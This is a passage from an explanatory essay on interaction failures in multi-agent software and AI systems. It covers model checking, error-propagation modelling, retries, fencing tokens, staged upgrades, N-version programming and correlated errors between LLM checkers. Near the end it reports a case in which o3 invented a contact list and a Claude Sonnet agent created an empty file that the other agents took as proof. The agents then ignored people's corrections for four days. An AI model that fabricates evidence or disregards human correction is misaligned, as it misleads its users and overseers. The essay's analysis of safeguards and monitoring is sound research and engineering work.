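### Searching every order of events

A *model checker* reduces this dependence on imagination. Engineers describe a simplified version of the system as a set of possible states and steps, and add rules that the system must never break. The checker then tries every possible step from every reachable state. If it finds a broken rule, it prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

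In the server race, change A has just failed. The monitor still has to read the failure rate, then undo the latest change if the rate is high. The repair agent still has to make change B. These three steps can interleave in three ways.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitor reads, monitor undoes A, agent makes B | The fix stays in place |
| Agent makes B, monitor reads a normal rate | The fix stays in place |
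| Monitor reads, agent makes B, monitor undoes B | The fault returns |

If the rule is that the monitor never undoes a change made after its last reading, the model checker will report the third order.

Model checkers can cover many possible orders of steps without storing each one, because many orders lead to the same state. Ten independent programs that each take one step can run in 3,628,800 orders, but together those orders pass through only 1,024 states. The number of states still grows so fast that engineers usually have to limit the number of agents, items or steps.

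STPA can supply the rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an agent that reschedules meetings. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The paper turns this hazard into a rule that no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient, then checks a model of the agent's tools in a program called Alloy. Without safeguards, Alloy quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data. With safeguards, it found none among all sequences up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. But the model relies on a label that marks the appointment as private, so if the label is wrong, an email can reveal the appointment without breaking the rule.

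### S-Bus and 20 million states

Khan (2026) used model checking on S-Bus, a system for agents that share text. S-Bus records which version of each item an agent has fetched and rejects the agent's write if any of those items has since changed. CoAgent would instead notify the agent and let it repair its work. In Khan's example, two agents read that a project uses one kind of database, and a third agent then switches the project to another. S-Bus would reject the first two agents' writes until they had read the new version.

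For three agents, the model checker explored all 20,763,484 states of the model and found no rule violations. For four agents, Khan had to reduce the model further, which left 2,811,301 states. A separate computer-checked proof covers any number of agents but relies on one basic assumption that it does not prove.

These results apply to the model, which differs from the real system in several ways. For example, Khan tested the program code but did not prove that it matches the model. The tests are reassuring, since S-Bus and two comparison systems rejected 427,308 conflicts in 472,750 attempted writes and let no corrupted write through.

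Another difference is that agents can use text already in their context, while S-Bus can record only what they fetch. In Khan's main workload, S-Bus could observe only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to in the same step. Keeping the record for a whole session raised this to 99.8% of the items agents said they had used. But agents often named items they had not used, so Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

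The model's most important omission is the meaning of the text. It represents a document as a version number, so two current documents can contradict each other without breaking a rule. Khan had several agents write to one shared text and asked a language model to judge the results. With S-Bus's protection, which kept every contribution as designed, the final text contradicted itself in every trial. Without it, the final text contradicted itself in 85.6% of trials, because agents overwrote some of each other's contradictions.

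### A detector with a proof

In a second paper, Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives exact definitions of four timing faults:

- An agent acts on a stale read.
- An agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available when it acts.
- An agent builds on work that another agent later withdraws.
- Tools take effect in the wrong order.

The model checker produced an example of each with only two agents, at most two shared items and at most four operations. A small model can therefore expose a fault, but finding none does not guarantee that a larger model has none.

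Khan also wrote a program that looks for these faults in the record of a run, and proved by computer that it reports a fault exactly when the record fits the definition. Unlike a model checker, this detector can find only races that happened in a recorded run. In sessions with GPT-4o, it found the first fault in 1%, 35% and 100% of runs, depending on the task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce those rates, so the figures do not show how common the fault is in practice. But Khan also reproduced one such fault, a lost update, in published software, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

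The definitions assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose an agent reads a travel date of 14 June, and the user changes it to 21 June before the agent books. The detector can show that the agent used an old date but, as Khan acknowledges, it can't show what the agent would have booked with the new one. The answer is fairly obvious for a flight, but it may not be for a change to one sentence in a long document.

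### Planting errors in the whole pipeline

Engineers have to run agents to find out how they respond to the meaning of a message. In a *planted-fault test*, they run a task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a known error in one message. Comparing the two runs shows whether the later agents correct the error, pass it on or make it worse. Singh and Pawar used this method to follow altered company figures through a pipeline.

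In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in groups of agents that answered questions using several Wikipedia passages. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, debates and votes. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when only one agent received the error, but by 16 to 27 points when the error was in material shared by several agents. Testers who corrupt only one agent's input at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the danger of a faulty shared source. Similarly, testing the hardware of one Ariane 5 unit would not have shown that its backup would fail too.

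The effect of a shared error depended on how the agents were connected. With one model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement that sent feedback to earlier agents.

### Predicting the whole from each agent's response

Testing every error in every arrangement of agents would take a great many tests, so Yu and colleagues developed REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It measures how each agent responds to bad input, then uses the connections between agents to calculate the effect on the whole group.

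Another language model compares the normal and corrupted runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. REPA then fits two tables of numbers, A and M, for each agent:

change in input = A × (changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = M × (change in input).

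To predict the final change, REPA multiplies the responses along each path through the group and adds the results. Suppose there is only one kind of error, and a planted error changes the first agent's output by 0.8. If the second agent passes on half of that change, the predicted final change is 0.4. If the second agent also reads the corrupted source directly, and this path adds 0.3, the prediction rises to 0.7. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, REPA treats each round as another set of steps.

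REPA was good at ranking situations by how strongly an error would spread. On new questions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simpler method, which ignored the connections and related the planted error directly to the final output, reached 0.36 to 0.58.

REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effects than at ranking them. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Accuracy also varied by subject. Across ten sets of questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. For questions about photosynthesis, REPA ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.82, but misjudged their size by 0.39 on average. An engineer could use REPA to decide which arrangement to test first, but not to show that an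 error will stay below a safe limit.

Yu and colleagues also used related measurements to find an agent they had disabled. They identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they looked only at how much each agent had changed. The fault was easy to recognise because the disabled agent wrote a placeholder instead of an answer.

In the main prediction tests, the model that assigned the scores received information about the planted error, which could have influenced the scores even though the model was instructed not to treat it as evidence. All the agents ran on Qwen models in fixed arrangements, so the results may not carry over to agents that choose their own tools and partners.

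REPA's formula also cannot represent a threshold like the one that turns a short server stop into a lasting overload, because it predicts that doubling an error doubles its effect. It predicts no change when nobody has altered the input, so it misses failures that begin with correct messages.

### Which mechanisms each method can reveal

| Method | Feedback loop | Race condition | Shifted input |
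|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Shows that a loop exists, but not whether errors in it grow | Prompts analysts to consider bad timing, but does not try every order | Reveals a mismatch if analysts think of the new input |
| Model checking | Finds endless cycles if the model includes the relevant delays and a rule against them | Finds every dangerous order within the limits of the model | Finds forbidden values, but not a change in what a text means |
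| Planted faults | Show whether an error grows during the rounds tested | Usually miss races, unless testers also control the timing | Show how agents respond to the inputs that testers chose |
| REPA | Estimates growth over a fixed number of rounds, without thresholds | Cannot reveal races, because it assumes a fixed order of steps | Predicts the effect of errors similar to those it was fitted on |

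Comparing contracts can also expose a shifted input, but only if someone has written down the assumption. In the server example, the engineers may never have noticed that the repair agent relied on reports with a single cause. A tester who planted only false statements would also miss the problem, because the new reports are accurate. Testers could expose it, even if nobody had predicted what would change, by running the repair agent on a copy of the server with a sample of real reports from the improved diagnosis agent.

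## Which designs keep an interaction failure from becoming an accident?

Analysis and testing will miss some interaction failures, so engineers also design systems to limit the harm when one occurs. Feedback loops, race conditions and shifted inputs need different protections, and each protection slows the system, costs money or loses work.

### Weakening feedback loops

The most direct way to stop a disturbance from growing is to lower the loop gain. The server in the earlier example can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It stayed overloaded after a two-second stop because clients tried each request up to three times. If clients may retry only a tenth of their requests, 1,680 requests are waiting when the server restarts instead of 2,400, and 880 arrive each second. The queue shrinks by 120 a second, so after about six seconds new requests get answers in time and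 the retries stop. However, if the network loses more than a tenth of all messages, some requests fail that another retry would have saved.

*Exponential backoff* makes a client wait longer before each retry, for example 1 second, then 2, then 4. Without random spacing, clients that disconnect together can keep retrying at the same time. Suppose 10,000 clients lose their connection at the same moment, and the server accepts 1,000 requests a second and rejects the rest. If every client follows the same schedule, they return in ten bursts, and the last ones connect after 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If each client instead picks a random moment within each waiting period, the server accepts 1,000 clients in the first second, 2,000 in the next two seconds and 4,000 in the next four. The remaining 3,000 spread their requests over the next eight seconds, so the server can accept them all,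 and every client is connected after 15 seconds.

Backoff postpones retries without cancelling them. It works if the server recovers while the clients wait, but if the overload lasts longer than the waits, each request still produces three attempts. A client that has lost only one message also waits longer than it needs to.

A controller that acts on old measurements needs a limit on how often or how much it changes the system. Suppose a service is ten servers short, and a new server takes five minutes to start. A controller that checks every minute and orders the missing ten each time will have ordered 50 before the first ten start work. If it waits five minutes after each order, it orders only ten, but it responds slowly when demand keeps rising. Counting the servers already on order avoids both problems, as long as the count is accurate. If nobody knows the delay, a cap on the total change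 still limits the damage. Amazon planned a cap of this kind on how much capacity a load balancer can remove.

Some proposals add delay on purpose. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, covers agents that belong to different organisations. It describes shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price and sends them all to the next one. The report suggests a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect, to dampen the swings and give people time to respond. The delay would give people time, but it might not dampen the swings. If the agents react just as strongly to older prices, the swings can grow, as they do in a corrector with delayed measurements.

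In software, a *circuit breaker* stops calls to a failing component. It counts recent failures and, above a set threshold, refuses all calls for a period such as 30 seconds, so the component gets no retries and has a chance to recover. It then lets one trial call through and resumes normal service if that call succeeds. But a circuit breaker also refuses calls that would have succeeded. If one of ten databases behind a service fails, a breaker that trips at a 10% failure rate cuts off the nine healthy ones too.

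The relays in the Iberian blackout worked on a similar principle, and each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still connected. Engineers therefore have to check how a tripped breaker affects the rest of the system, as well as whether it protects its own component. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of actions, spending and tool calls, but acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to determine.

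### Rejecting late writes

The simplest protection against race conditions is to check a record's version when writing to it, but if many agents try to update the same record at once, most of their writes fail and they have to redo the work.

A *fencing token* is a number that helps a data store reject writes from a program whose lock has expired. Locks usually expire after a set time so that a crashed program can't block others forever. But a slow program may outlast its lock and write anyway, without detecting that the lock has expired. The lock service therefore issues a higher number with each new lock, and the data store rejects any request with a lower number than the highest it has received. In this example, two agents edit a shop's price list and each lock lasts 60 seconds.

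| Time | Event | Highest token seen by the store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent A gets the lock with token 33 and reads the prices | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lock expires while A is still reasoning | 33 |
| 65 s | Agent B gets the lock with token 34 and reads the prices | 34 |
| 80 s | B writes new prices with token 34 | 34 |
| 90 s | A tries to write with token 33, and the store rejects the write | 34 |

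Without tokens, A's late write would have erased B's prices. The store must record the token when B reads as well as when B writes. Otherwise, A could write at 70 seconds, and B would overwrite that change without having read it.

The same rule could have prevented Amazon's outage if the DNS record had stored the newest plan's number and rejected any older plan. Fencing tokens work only if every system the agent writes to checks them. A company can add the check to its own database, but not to a supplier's website. An agent whose write is rejected also loses its work, unless the system lets it repair only the affected steps, as CoAgent does.

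### Leaving time to undo an action

If a late action gets through, people may still be able to reverse it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent spends several days negotiating for server hardware. The company authorises $20,000 by mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A second check just before the purchase would probably have caught this stale read.

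Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, during which the company could cancel the order. This protects against mistakes nobody thought to check for, but the supplier has to wait before it can rely on the sale. Once the supplier has shipped the goods or hired a subcontractor, cancelling no longer restores the original situation.

### Checking inputs while the system runs

Engineers can protect a component from shifted inputs by turning its assumptions into checks that run on every input. If an input fails a check, the component can reject it, request a better one or use a safe default.

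Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel assistant that passes requests to a booking agent. A contractor asks for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant forwards the request in ordinary prose, without specifying a departure airport or class of travel. Most travellers at the company are executives based at head office, so the booking agent treats the contractor as one and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the assistant had been required to fill in a form with these details, the empty fields would have made the booking agent ask for them before booking.

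A completed form can still mislead, because two companies may mean different things by a field such as "deadline" or "authorised". Like the lists of quantities in Bu and colleagues' pipelines, a form also has no room for facts that its designer did not expect. Sending the original request along with the form reduces this risk but makes the inputs longer.

The right fallback depends on the system. A shop's assistant can stop and wait for a person, but a rocket in flight can't. The next component must also be able to recognise the fallback. In Cloudflare's outage, it couldn't tell that a bot score of zero was one.

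### Introducing upgrades in stages

An upgrade to one component can shift the inputs of the next, so engineers often introduce it in stages. They first test the new version in isolation. They may then run it in *shadow mode*, where it receives the same live inputs as the current version but only the current version acts. If it does well, they activate it, watch the results, and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

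In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested such a process on a simulated robot arm with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They wrote 42 upgrades, 24 of them deliberately faulty, and screened them before activation.

| Upgrades | Number | Blocked by screening |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs or outputs | 6 | 6 |
| Wider permissions | 6 | 6 |
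| Worse behaviour | 6 | 6 |
| Faults close to the passing threshold | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless | 18 | 0 |

The screening blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the harmless ones, but the test was highly artificial because Qin and colleagues designed the faults to match the properties their checks measure. The checks caught every obvious fault and missed every borderline one, so the 75% detection rate mainly reflects how many of each kind they chose to include. With 12 borderline faults instead of six, the rate would have been 60%.

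The harmless upgrades may also have been unusually easy to recognise. In a later test with three sets of operating rules, the process caught every faulty upgrade but apparently rejected more than half of the harmless ones. The paper defines that error rate inconsistently, but it states that the process rejected some harmless upgrades under stricter rules.

Another experiment suggests that caution can limit performance gains. After six rounds of upgrades, the arm that accepted every new version succeeded at 72.9% of its tasks, compared with 67.4% for the arm that used the staged process and 65.5% for the one that never changed. The staged process kept only about a quarter of the improvement, although the results varied too much between runs for these differences to be reliable. But it never activated an unsafe version in the last round, while the arm that accepted everything activated one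 in 60% of runs.

Shadow mode found 40% of the problems that Qin and colleagues detected before activation. But it misses interaction failures because the new version's output never reaches the next component. To see how that component would respond, engineers have to run a second copy of it, which raises the cost. Restoring the old version worked in only about 80% of the cases where conditions changed after an upgrade.

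### Do independent programs fail independently?

Engineers often rely on redundancy when they can't make a single component reliable enough. An identical copy doesn't help against a design error, as the Ariane 5 backup unit showed. So in *N-version programming*, separate teams write different programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority result. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two particular programs will both fail on one input in a million.

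Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for an imaginary missile-defence system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted program.

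The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To find how often independent programs would fail together, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate P₀, the chance that none fails on a given input, and P₁, the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is then

1 − P₀ − P₁.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this predicts about 127 shared failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared faults. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered only one of the two possible angles between them, zero or 180 degrees.

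Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their experiment used one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some supporters of the method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Anyone who assumes that the versions fail independently still has to justify that assumption. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

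*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents built on 23 models received the same specification and wrote programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to assume that the smallest circle enclosing three points must pass through all of them, when a smaller circle sometimes exists. Changing the programming language did not prevent this mistake.

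Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the failures, and discarding it would have reduced the single-program average to 173 without any voting. Voting is therefore good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voting programs share.

### Using one model to check another

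Many AI pipelines use one language model to check another's work, which helps only if the checker notices the other model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the link with accuracy suggests that better models will not automatically make more independent mistakes.

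A checker catches fewer errors when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a worker model and a checker each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and the checker raises an alarm whenever their answers differ. If their errors are independent and each question has three equally likely wrong answers, an error gets through on 0.33% of questions (10% × 10% × 1/3). Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the worker gets wrong, and when both are wrong they choose the same answer 60% of the time. An error then gets through on 3% of questions, nine times as many. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared.

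Newer studies of forecasting have found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Some models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could affect these figures.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how many independent forecasters a group of agents is worth. Its results fit a standard formula, in which N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

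N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Ten agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. By the same calculation, even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only 1/ρ independent forecasters, where ρ is the correlation, or about 1.5 with the same model and 2.5 with different models.

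*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, so the amount of "excess" agreement found by such measurements depends on what the researcher assumes about difficulty. This matters for explaining the errors, but a shared error gets past the checker whatever its cause. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs. The cause does affect the remedy, because using a different model won't help much if the question itself is hard.

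Agents that can read each other's work may stop checking it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which OpenAI's o3, working with other agents on an event, invented a list of 93 contacts. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then created an empty file named after the list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. A check against something outside the models, such as a database, a calculation or a test with a known answer, is more likely to catch an error that they share.

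### When safeguards cause trouble

Perrow's objection to safeguards applies to these measures too, since each one is a new component that can interact badly with the others. Even identical safeguards can do this, as retries show. Suppose program A calls B, B calls C, and C calls a database. Each of the three programs makes up to three attempts at a call before giving up, which is sensible on its own. If the database fails, one request to A produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts on the database. If only A retries, the request produces three.

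Removing a connection adds no new component, so Dulac and colleagues' reply applies here as well. The Ariane 5 team, for example, could have switched off the alignment program at lift-off. Waymo's cars no longer have to request help at every dark traffic light in a large power cut. Reid and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a fixed sequence of model calls would be enough before using an autonomous agent.

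This reply is convincing when the connection has little or no use. But removing a connection can remove protection, as it did when Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Even a harmless separation has drawbacks, since agents that work on separate copies of a project have to merge them later. It therefore makes sense to remove unnecessary connections first, then add safeguards to those that remain and analyse each safeguard as carefully as any other component.

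### When several organisations own the agents

A company can apply any of these measures to its own agents, but it can't make another company's agents wait, check a token or reverse a purchase. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much control the organisations share. The table applies their distinction to four measures.

| Measure | One organisation owns every agent | Several organisations accept common rules | No common rules |
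|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message formats | The owner sets them | The shared platform enforces them | Organisations can adopt them voluntarily |
| Circuit breakers | The owner can stop the whole system | The platform can slow or pause all participants | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |
| Undoing actions | The owner restores an earlier state | The rules set cancellation periods and settle disputes | Nobody can coordinate it across platforms |
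| Testing the whole system | The owner tests all agents together | Participants test their agents jointly | Each organisation tests its own agents against simulated opponents |

A company that owns every agent in its customer-service system may plan only for agents it controls, but a customer can send their own agent to ask for a refund.

Common rules matter most for measures that disadvantage the participant who adopts them but benefit the others. A client that backs off during an overload helps everyone, but one that retries immediately may get served first. Reid and colleagues argue the same about agents that share a limited resource: those that hold back lose out to those that don't, so the platform has to enforce quotas. They set out options but do not measure how well they work, and the companies they consulted still rarely deliberately connect agents across different parts of their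 business.

The largest gap is in settings without common rules. Financial markets can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no operator can halt a failure spreading through many independent platforms. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange such a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.
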